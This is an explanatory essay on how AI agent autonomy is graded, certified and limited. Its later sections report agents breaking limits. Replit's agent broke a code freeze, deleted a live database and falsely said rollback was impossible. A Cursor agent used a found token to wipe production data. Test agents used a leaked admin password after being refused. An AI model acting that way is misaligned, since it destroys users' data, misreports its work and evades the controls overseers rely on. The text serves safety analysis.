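Their paper has a separate scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, named after the role of the AI: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. (These names are easy to confuse with Feng's, since the consultant is the AI at Morris Level 2 but the user at Feng Level 3.) For each level, they estimate how capable a system must be to "unlock" it, meaning that this way of working is likely to succeed. They expected Competent AGI to unlock the AI as collaborator, and thought that a fully autonomous agent would probably require Exceptional AGI or better.

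The two papers are closer than Feng and colleagues suggest. Morris and colleagues state that growing capabilities unlock new ways of working with AI "but do not determine them", and that the best level for a task need not be the highest one available. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may want a manually driven one for lessons, for pleasure or for when the sensors fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how to judge claims about AGI, also treats Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale as separate from the capability rating.

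Feng and colleagues are right that an agent's capability doesn't determine its level of autonomy, as the refund agent's approval step illustrates. A developer can also set the level too high. "Unlocking" is a forecast of what will work, and a company can still release an agent to run unattended before it can do the job well on its own.

But Morris and colleagues are right that some levels require particular abilities. If an agent has to stop before every action, fixed code in the scaffold can enforce this, so the model doesn't have to judge when to stop. A Feng Level 3 agent has to recognise when the user's opinion would help, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Morris and colleagues say that tests of AGI should cover the ability to know when to ask for help, and they suspect that their own top three levels may only work well in systems that have it. Feng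 and colleagues list the same problem as an open question.

This limits how far anyone can separate the two properties. If a developer designs an agent for Feng Level 4 but its model fails to classify deleting a folder as consequential, the agent will delete the folder with no more supervision than at Feng Level 5. A list of actions that always need approval reduces the agent's dependence on the model's classification, but only for the actions somebody thought to list.

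### Autonomy certificates

If autonomy is a design decision, other people need a way to find out what the developer decided. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

To obtain a certificate, the developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on a safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a stated setting. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. It would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The certificate would be stored with the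 agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help testers decide where to look. Testers might concentrate on long-term planning for an agent certified at Feng Level 4 or 5, and on the component that decides when to consult the user for one at Feng Level 2 or 3. Certificates could also help developers who combine agents, because a team of only Feng Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Feng Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

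The "no higher" condition will be hard to verify for some agents. An inspector can read a rule in the scaffold that blocks every action until the user consents. But if the agent stops only because its model tends to ask, the inspector can only sample its behaviour, and the sample may not be representative.

Feng and colleagues would also require a certificate to be renewed when an agent's tools or environment change, for example when it gains a tool that can change a database, because such changes can alter when the agent involves its user. Minor updates would go through a faster procedure. Model providers also update their models regularly, so some agents might need several renewals a year, and somebody would have to decide which updates were minor.

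A lower certified level would not always mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues make this point themselves by comparing an agent that can earn money on its own with one that can do so only after its user clicks "approve". Safety tests that measure unaided success might rate the second agent as safer, although the two are similarly risky in practice.

### What assisted evaluation measures

A third party that issues certificates needs some way to check an agent's level. Ordinary benchmarks won't do, in Feng and colleagues' view, because they measure capability. They sketch an alternative called assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI stands by to help the agent:

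1. The evaluator chooses a threshold *T*, such as 80% of tasks completed, and runs the agent with no help at all. If it reaches *T*, it is at Feng Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the standby user gives the kind of help typical of Feng Level 4, such as approvals and refusals, and keeps a record of it. If the agent still falls short, the next round adds help typical of Feng Level 3, and so on.
3. Once the agent reaches *T*, the evaluator uses the record of the user's involvement to assign a level.

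Let *A*₅ be the agent's score when it works alone, and *A*ₗ its score with the help typical of a lower level *l*. The assigned level is then, in effect, the highest one at which the agent passes:

*L* = max { *l* : *A*ₗ ≥ *T* }

A hypothetical agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can consult the user. If the evaluator sets *T* at 80%, the agent is at Feng Level 3. If the developer then replaces the model with a stronger one that completes 82% alone, the agent moves to Feng Level 5, even though the developer hasn't changed the rules for when it consults anyone. The original agent would also have reached Feng Level 5 if the evaluator had set *T* at 60%.

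The procedure therefore seems to measure capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. They describe the first round as an evaluation of the agent's "fully autonomous capabilities". The problem arises because they first write that an evaluation should measure how much user involvement an agent *requests*, but the procedure finds the minimum it *needs*. How much an agent requests depends largely on how developers designed it, whereas the minimum it needs depends on its ability and the difficulty of the tasks.

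The difference matters most for an agent that performs badly and never consults anyone. In real use, it works without anyone's involvement, so by definition it operates at Feng Level 5. In an assisted evaluation, it keeps failing until the user takes over most of the work, which puts it at Feng Level 2 or 1. A certificate based on that result would make a reckless agent look closely supervised.

The method detects some aspects of design. If the scaffold makes an agent wait for approval, the agent will wait indefinitely in the first round and fail, and the evaluator will correctly rule out Feng Level 5. But the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether an agent waited or blundered. Only the user's record shows this, so an evaluator who wanted to measure design would rely mainly on it. The evaluator could keep a user available throughout, include tasks the agent can easily do alone,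 and note how often the agent asks, what it asks about, and what it does when the user says no.

The original test would still be useful alongside that one. If a company lets its agent run at Feng Level 5 but the agent needs Feng Level 3 help to reach the threshold, the agent has more freedom than its abilities justify. Bradshaw and colleagues considered this mismatch dangerous. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea and report no trial of it.

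### Thirty products on the scale

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used Feng levels to describe 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Because Feng is the first author of the scale and a co-author of the index, the annotators are more likely to have understood the levels as intended, but people who had no part in the scale might have assigned different ones.

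According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the researchers gathered 95 candidates by querying language models, checked them against other lists, and then screened them. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least Feng Level 2, make at least three tool calls on its own, and have access to change things as well as view them. It also needed either a large audience (at least 10,000 searches, for example) or a prominent developer, such as one valued at a billion dollars or more. It had to be public, ready to use and general-purpose, which excluded tools that can only write code. Because the index leaves out agents below Feng Level 2, it can't show how common low autonomy is among AI products in general.

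Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. They relied on documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and opened accounts where they could, but they ran no experiments. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections. Just under a quarter responded, and only four of 30 offered substantive comments.

| Category | Agents | Typical Feng levels | Ratings of individual products |
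|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | Anthropic's Claude Code 1–4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent 2–4 |
| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | Perplexity's Comet 4–5, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas 2–4 |
| Enterprise, during set-up | 13 | 1–2 | HubSpot's Breeze 1–3, Salesforce's agent builder 1 |
| Enterprise, once running | the same 13 | 3–5 | HubSpot's Breeze 5, Salesforce's agent 3 |

Most products span a range of levels because their autonomy depends on the mode and the task. Claude Code, a coding agent, resembles a simple chatbot when the user limits it to planning, but it can take many steps without asking when automatic approval is on. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry gives a reason for each level: the user can take over the agent's browser and hand it back (Feng Level 2), the agent can ask for feedback (Feng Level 3), and in some cases it goes ahead if the user doesn't answer (Feng Level 4). The user may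 not know which of these a request will trigger.

The typical ranges are only a rough guide. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent go above the range for chat agents, and a chart in the conference version of the *2025 AI Agent Index* puts Atlas at Feng Levels 2 to 4, mostly below the range for browser agents.

Enterprise agents show the largest change in the user's role between set-up and use. An employee builds the agent on a visual canvas, choosing its triggers and tools, and can ask the software for help. Afterwards, the agent may start by itself whenever an email arrives or a record changes, and run with nobody involved. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

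The index's most worrying results are about missing safety information. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, including safeguards, sandboxing, test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The missing share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

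The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", only four of which have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many companies publish only tests of the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and scaffold that also determine what an agent does.

Staufer and colleagues also found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, including HubSpot's Breeze. The index places running Breeze agents at Feng Level 5, where the one control Feng and colleagues require is an emergency off switch. HubSpot may well have one, because the annotators recorded only what companies had made public, but a switch that customers can't find in an emergency would not help them much.

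### Levels from documents and from code

A product's documents are good evidence of which controls it has. If the manual describes a button for taking over, or an approval step before each purchase, an annotator can reasonably conclude that the user is more than an observer. But the documents are poor evidence of how often the agent asks the user for input, whether it asks at the right moments, or whether users read its requests before approving them.

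Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, shows that an agent's level can be uncertain. In the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the annotators were unsure whether it was at Feng Level 4 or 5 because they hadn't seen it ask for approval. But LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* (2025) reproduces a post of 14 November 2025 in which Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, mentioned asking for the user's permission among the improvements to Comet's assistant. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reported that the assistant pauses for permission before logging in to an account or making a purchase.

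If those reports are accurate, Comet belonged at Feng Level 4 for logins and purchases more than six weeks before the index's cut-off date. But both reports repeat the company's description, so they don't establish how reliably the browser pauses. The annotators could have learned more by testing it on a few checkout pages.

Evaluators can also assess autonomy by reading an application's code without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern its possible impact: which actions it can take and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: how freely its agents interact, how often they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

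Many of the ratings are based directly on settings. In AutoGen, a developer sets each agent to seek human input always, never, or only at the end of a task. Another setting determines whether the code an agent writes runs inside a container, a closed environment that protects the computer around it. Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose those defaults have a good deal of influence over how autonomous the agents are.

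Three researchers rated every application. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.64 overall. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add custom tools that are easy to miss or hard to judge. A level assigned from a product page deserves some caution, since even trained raters who had the code disagreed this much about what an agent can do.

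Code inspection fits Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy better than their own assisted evaluation does, since settings record what developers designed. They object that code doesn't show how the agent and user interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. One agent may talk to the user at every step while a dozen others work behind it without human input. An agent set to consult the user "always" may carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. It isn't clear whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on which kinds of action require approval.

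Access is the more practical obstacle, because 23 of the 30 products in the index are fully closed and outsiders could inspect them only with the companies' cooperation. The other seven have published the code of their agent framework, but Staufer and colleagues relied on documentation and readme files for open-source agents rather than the code.

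## A scale by what the program hands to the model, and the argument against full autonomy

Feng levels describe what an agent leaves for its user to do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much control over a program's flow the developer has given the model. The scale has five steps, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems at the highest step.

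### From showing an answer to running new code

This scale adapts one that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published with smolagents, its software library for building agents. The table applies each step to the refund shop and illustrates it with a line of simplified code.

| Mitchell level | What the model decides | Code | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | `show(model(email))` | People control every step |
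| Router | Which branch runs | `refund() if model(email) == "return" else ask_staff()` | People write the branches, and the model picks one |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, with which inputs | `run(model.tool, model.inputs)` | People supply the tools, and the model picks one and fills in the details |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the loop continues | `while model.continues(): run(model.next_step())` | People supply the tools, and the model decides which to use, when, and for how long |
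| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | `run(model.write_code(request))` | The model controls the steps and what they consist of |

A simple processor might summarise the customer's email for an employee. The shop's email-sorting workflow is a router. The refund agent in τ-bench is a multi-step agent, because people wrote its tools but the model decides what to do next and when to stop. The shop would reach the top level only if it let the model write its own refund program and run it on the order database.

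The steps don't form a strict ladder. A chatbot reaches the top step, writing and running new code, even if it only runs two lines of Python to add up a column of figures and then stops. Yet it does much less by itself than a multi-step agent that works through a hundred orders with fixed tools. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* includes a later version of the original table, which gives tool calls and multi-step agents the same number of stars. This version gives its top rating to "Code Agents" and to systems in which one agent can start another, and it doesn't use the phrase "fully autonomous".

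### The argument, premise by premise

In their own terms, Mitchell and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. With each step up the scale, people cede more control to the system.
2. The more control they cede, the more risks to people arise.
3. Safety risks are the most worrying, because they affect human life and, through it, other values.
4. On the four lower steps, developers control the code the agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that creates and runs new code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee.
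5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and people can keep the useful parts of partial autonomy without it.
6. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents, and people should always keep some level of control.

If risk simply grew with each level of the scale, the argument would also count against routers and multi-step agents. The claim about new code justifies rejecting only the highest level.

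Mitchell and colleagues give examples of the risks of ceding control. An agent with access to a bank account so that it can shop for its user could also empty the account. An agent that works through the screen as a person would can delete files or use a stored credit card without setting off any warning. Actions that look safe one at a time can also combine into something harmful, as the airline workarounds showed in a mild form.

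The argument against full autonomy also draws on the history of nuclear false alarms. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The incident is a good reason to keep a person between a computer and an irreversible act. It is a weaker reason to single out agents that write code, since those computers wrote none and a router connected to a missile would be just as alarming.

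Some researchers want full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues cite the views that complete agents would help people understand human intelligence, that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, it should not have full autonomy.

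### Risks that rise and risks that may not

Mitchell and colleagues support the second premise, that risk grows as people cede control, with a review of fourteen values. For each value, they discuss possible benefits and risks, then judge how the risk changes as autonomy increases.

They judge that the risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. People who cede control over their data have fewer ways to prevent a leak, and guardrails cover only the problems people foresaw. They judge that the risks to efficiency, relevance and sustainability may or may not rise. An accurate agent saves its user more time the more it does alone, but an inaccurate one can leave errors that take longer to fix than the original task would have taken. An agent with more freedom might use more energy or find a better way to save it.

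They also identify risks that come from the underlying model and so exist at every level. For example, a model trained on biased text can produce a biased summary even as a simple processor with no tools.

The review's findings are therefore more mixed than the paper's summary, which claims that risks to people increase with autonomy. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also stronger than the review supports, because an appendix lists benefits at that level, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs in sustainability. Mitchell and colleagues may mean that none of these benefits is worth the risk, but that is a judgement about how to weigh benefits against risks.

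These ratings are not measurements, and the appendix entries for the top level describe worst cases, such as an agent that acts on entirely fictional scenarios "without possibility of verification or correction". It is hard to accept that this describes every program that writes code, since people can read code, test it, and undo many of its effects. But they may not bother, and an agent can produce code much faster than anyone can read it.

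### What "beyond predefined constraints" would have to mean

Agents now routinely write and run code. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, addyo describes how software engineers hand them whole tasks with a goal, some constraints and criteria for when the work is done. OpenAI's Codex has a goal mode in which the agent repeatedly plans, acts, tests and reviews, and Claude Code has similar commands. Engineers increasingly rely on evidence the agent can supply, such as passing tests and screenshots.

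Agents often act by writing code, even when they aren't meant for programming. Hugging Face recommends code over the usual structured tool calls because a model can combine several actions in one script, store intermediate results and express almost anything a computer can do. Models have also seen plenty of good code in training.

Products that write and run code are already common, so if that were enough for full autonomy, fully autonomous agents would be common too. But Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that none were in operation, which can be true only if they define full autonomy differently. Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", so their position depends on what that qualifier means, and it has at least three possible meanings.

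It could mean that the agent goes beyond the functions its developers wrote. Any new code does that, even two lines that add up a column of figures, so a ban on this basis would cover most coding agents and many chatbots, no matter what precautions were taken.

It could mean that nothing limits what the new code can do. Hugging Face's *Agents* says that a smolagents code agent can run its code in a sandbox or directly on the user's machine, and it calls the second option "potentially unsecure". On this reading, the same agent could be fully autonomous when its code runs directly on the user's machine but not when it runs in a sandbox. The objection would then be to where the code runs, and a developer could meet it by changing a setting.

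Or it could mean that the agent can change or get around the limits people have set. This reading fits the rest of the argument best, because Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent might design a process that overrides a guardrail, and they call for ways to verify that agents cannot override human constraints. This reading also explains why the top step would differ in kind from the others. On the lower steps, a limit in fixed code, such as the shop's 100-dollar cap on each refund, holds whatever the model outputs.

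Whether a limit holds against new code depends on how developers enforce it. One predefined constraint is a "deny" rule, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, blocks a tool even when the user has chosen the mode that skips permission checks. But if a rule blocks only a tool for deleting files and the agent can still run Python, the agent could delete the same files with a short script. The agent might also remove the rule if it is stored in a file the agent can edit.

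A restriction enforced by the operating system is more dependable, because it applies to any program the agent writes. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. It also has an optional sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. Developers can list the permitted functions for an agent with fixed tools, but if an agent writes code, they have to limit what its code can do and prevent the agent from changing those limits.

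*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) similarly recommends building limits into an agent's structure from the start instead of patching problems as they appear. It reaches this recommendation through a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to earn as much reward as it can within fixed limits, such as a maximum number of actions.

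Read this way, the claim that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents is narrow and easy to defend, since few people would argue for an agent that can remove its own restrictions. In practice, it is hard to find out whether a given agent can do this. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine of their 30 agents, so outsiders can't tell from the documentation of most of these products what limits apply to the code.

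### Full autonomy in a closed environment

Some researchers who share the worry would still make exceptions. Feng and colleagues allow one for agents in a sandbox. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing Mitchell and colleagues, agree that full autonomy is not a desirable goal in general, because the people in charge lose control. They would make an exception where the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning it dependably pursues what people intend.

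Part of this disagreement is over what "fully autonomous" means. A fully autonomous agent in Feng and colleagues' sense (Feng Level 5) can work inside a sandbox it can't change, in which case it isn't acting beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell and colleagues could accept such an agent without giving up their conclusion, if they meant the third reading of their qualifier.

The exception depends on the environment staying closed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping. The results also have to leave the sandbox eventually to be useful. A program that an agent wrote in isolation can do damage once somebody installs it on a live system, so the sandbox only postpones the need for a check.

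### Autonomy as one of four dimensions

A second reply is that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that greater autonomy can leave fewer opportunities for human review, but argues that the effect on safety depends on which actions the system can take, what it has access to and how serious an error would be.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework makes it possible to keep these things apart. It grades an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

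- **Autonomy (A)** ranges from A.0, where the system does only what its principal, the person or group it acts for, dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight.
- **Efficacy (E)** is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
- **Goal complexity (GC)** ranges from no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to goals with many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order. At GC.5 the agent can also generate goals of its own.
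- **Generality (G)** is the range of tasks the agent can handle, from one speciality, such as a single game, to every human cognitive task.

The efficacy grade combines two judgements. One is how much the agent can change its environment: not at all, a little, substantially or comprehensively. The other is what kind of environment it is. "Simulated" environments have controlled boundaries, and people can often reset them. In "mediated" ones, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In "physical" ones, it acts on material things directly. An agent that can only observe always gets E.0. For the rest, the matrix amounts to a sum:

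E = *i* + *s*

Here *i* is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and *s* is 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. An agent with constrained impact in the physical world (1 + 2) gets the same grade as one with comprehensive impact in a simulation (3 + 0).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the four grades to profile real systems, including AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go) and a Waymo self-driving car.

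| | AlphaGo | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and the Waymo car are only one grade apart in autonomy. AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, though people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. The Waymo car needs only occasional remote help. They differ much more in efficacy, because AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game, while the car shares the road with people and could cause a collision that nobody can reverse.

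A rule based only on the autonomy grade can restrict the wrong system. If AlphaGo's developers raised it to A.5 by letting it start its own games, and Waymo lowered its cars to A.3, the rule would restrict AlphaGo more tightly, even though the cars could still kill someone and the worst likely result from AlphaGo would be some wasted electricity.

The other two dimensions affect how people can evaluate and regulate an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an agent that balances many long-term subgoals is much harder to evaluate than a simple summarising agent, whose work a tester can compare with summaries written by people. A highly general agent may also cause problems in several sectors at once, so rules for a single industry may not be enough.

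The efficacy matrix suits games and cars better than software agents. An agent that deletes a company's records doesn't fit its categories of simulated, mediated and physical environments. No person stands between the agent's command and the result, the environment isn't physical, and without a backup nobody can reset it as they could a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3, explaining that it acted mainly through people but could also affect the world more directly through other programs. They acknowledge that the matrix needs refinement and suggest adding speed, scale or reversibility. Reversibility would probably improve it most for software agents.

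The four dimensions show that autonomy alone is a poor basis for a ban, but they don't fully answer Mitchell and colleagues, whose top step involves more than autonomy. Developers can list the actions available to an agent with fixed tools, but an agent that can write code can do almost anything its access rights allow. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, identifies five changes in tools that increase risk. One is the move from tools written by people to tools written by AI. The others are moves from reading to acting, from constrained to unconstrained environments, from low to high stakes, and from small-scale to wide-ranging use.

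The survey of autonomy-induced security risks adds that more autonomy can change the kind of risk as well as the amount. A person supervises the agent at lower levels, but at higher levels the agent may take irreversible actions by itself, and may keep repeating them if nothing external can stop it.

### One product on two scales

The Mitchell and Feng scales can rate Claude Code very differently. Claude Code writes and runs programs, so it is a fully autonomous agent on the Mitchell scale if creating and running new code is enough to qualify. The AI Agent Index places it anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4 on the Feng scale.

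Users can easily change its Feng level. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, pressing Shift+Tab switches a running session to the next mode. In Manual mode, the user reviews every action, while another mode lets the agent edit files without asking. Each switch changes how much say the user has, but the agent's place on the Mitchell scale stays the same because it can write and run code whether or not it has to ask first.

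The scales can rank two systems in opposite orders. The shop could build an agent that processes returned parcels overnight with three fixed tools, decides for itself when the work is finished, and never consults anyone. It would be a multi-step agent on the Mitchell scale, one level below Claude Code, but at Level 5 on the Feng scale, above Claude Code in any mode.

Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The shop's manager can learn from the Feng level that nobody will see a mistaken refund before it goes out. The shop's engineers can use the Mitchell level to judge whether they can make the agent safe by checking a list of three tools or also have to control what any program it writes could do.

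## Action: a coding agent that deleted a company's live database

An agent that can run commands can do anything its access rights allow, including things its user has told it not to do. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for founders of software companies, learned this in July 2025 while using Replit, a service whose coding agent builds and runs apps from plain-language descriptions. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he was delighted at first. Within days he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his subscription, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July he posted that its agent had deleted his database.

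### An instruction to change nothing

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project also had a file of standing instructions that required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it.

During the freeze, a database query came back empty. The agent then ran `npm run db:push`, a command that normally makes a database's tables match the app's code, and wiped the live data. SaaStr lists the losses as 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

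Lemkin had repeated some instructions eleven times in capital letters, though accounts differ on which. SaaStr links the capitals to the freeze, while The Register quotes his remark about them after a description of how the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. This explanation, which Fortune (2025) reported as an admission, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model has no separate record of why it chose a command.

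The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it may have had nothing to base an answer on. The app was only a demo, according to heise, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work because of the episode.

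Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". It happened because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent meant to be developing software could write to real records.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. NDTV reports that he also pointed to Replit's one-click restore and promised Lemkin a refund, a review of the incident, and a mode in which the agent could only chat and plan. Replit later released that mode, according to Tessl. By 1 August, the agent could also consult the company's documentation, according to Replit's release notes.

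Replit's current documentation describes a much smaller action space. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. If the agent adds or removes tables during development, those changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user to approve it. A careless user can still approve a harmful change. If that happens, customers on the Core plan can restore the database to an earlier point in the past seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

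SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had reason to doubt it because, by his account, the agent broke his freeze again seconds after he wrote on 20 July that nobody could enforce one in apps like Replit.

Two months after the incident, Replit announced autonomy settings from Low to Max in its release notes. At Max, the agent plans entirely by itself. So Replit was giving its agent more autonomy while narrowing its access to live data.

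### How a request becomes an effect

A language model only produces text. For that text to delete a database, four things have to happen:

1. The model makes a tool call, such as "run this command".
2. The scaffold checks the request. It may reject a tool that doesn't exist, block a forbidden command, or ask the user for approval.
3. The scaffold carries out the request under some identity, such as a database account or a token (a string of characters that programs use like a password). The outside system checks what that identity may do.
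4. The outside system makes the change.

The chance that a forbidden action takes effect at any one step is roughly

*P* = *r* × *c* × *a*

where *r* is the chance that the model requests it, *c* is the chance that the scaffold lets the request through, and *a* is 1 if the identity has the necessary right and 0 if it doesn't.

An instruction in plain language affects only *r*. Lemkin's warnings may well have lowered it, but the model draws its action from a range of possible ones, so no wording can guarantee that *r* is zero. Even a small chance of a breach adds up over a long project, as other errors do. The database can't enforce the instruction, because it receives only the command. When *a* is zero, *P* is zero at every step, whatever the model's reasoning.

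### A token meant for web addresses

This guarantee depends on the list of identities an agent can use. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests, when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

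The agent needed a token for this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent deleted the live volume in a single call that took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

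Crane published his account before the outcome was known. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of practices for running such agents, describes what is apparently the same nine-second deletion but says the backups could not be recovered. Railway's account contradicts that claim. Railway keeps additional disaster backups at another site.

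Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token led users towards the broadest kind. Either way, the token allowed far more than its job required. Railway delayed volume deletions made on its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

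Both incidents happened because the agent had too much access. Each agent was doing development or test work but could destroy live data, and written rules against doing so didn't stop it. Replit's agent had this access by design, while Cursor's agent used a token it found, which nobody had given it for the task. Separate development and live databases would have protected Lemkin. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, but it needed tokens with narrower permissions, stored where the agent couldn't read them.

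An experiment suggests that the use of stray passwords isn't an isolated event. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents restricted accounts and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, nearly always after the database had refused a request. Most of the time they used it to try to make a change that was part of the task. The researchers used small models that run on a laptop, so the rate may be quite different for the models companies usually deploy.

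### What makes an action space dangerous

The first limit to consider is whether an agent can write as well as read. Replit gives its agent a read-only copy of live data, so the agent can investigate a fault in the data without making it worse. Reading still carries risks, since an agent can expose private records, and the agent at PocketOS gained the power to delete by reading a file.

Reach is how much one action can affect. In February 2026, as Kaya and colleagues recount, an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes a whole set of cloud resources, using an out-of-date record of those resources. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. The hosting provider found an internal copy a day later. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, attributes 25 to an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment,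 recipient or amount, and another 27 to high-impact actions that lacked the confirmation or limit a human process would have required.

Whether an agent's action can be undone depends mostly on the system it acts on. Kaya and colleagues ran the same tasks on several kinds of database without preparing any backups. On Cassandra, agents destroyed protected data in 62 of 432 trials, but the researchers could restore it every time because Cassandra saves a copy before it empties or drops a table. On PostgreSQL, 59 of 432 trials ended in permanent loss. The model and the tasks were the same, so a company can reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes without changing the agent. Some companies have been less lucky than Lemkin and Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and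 reportedly erased months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

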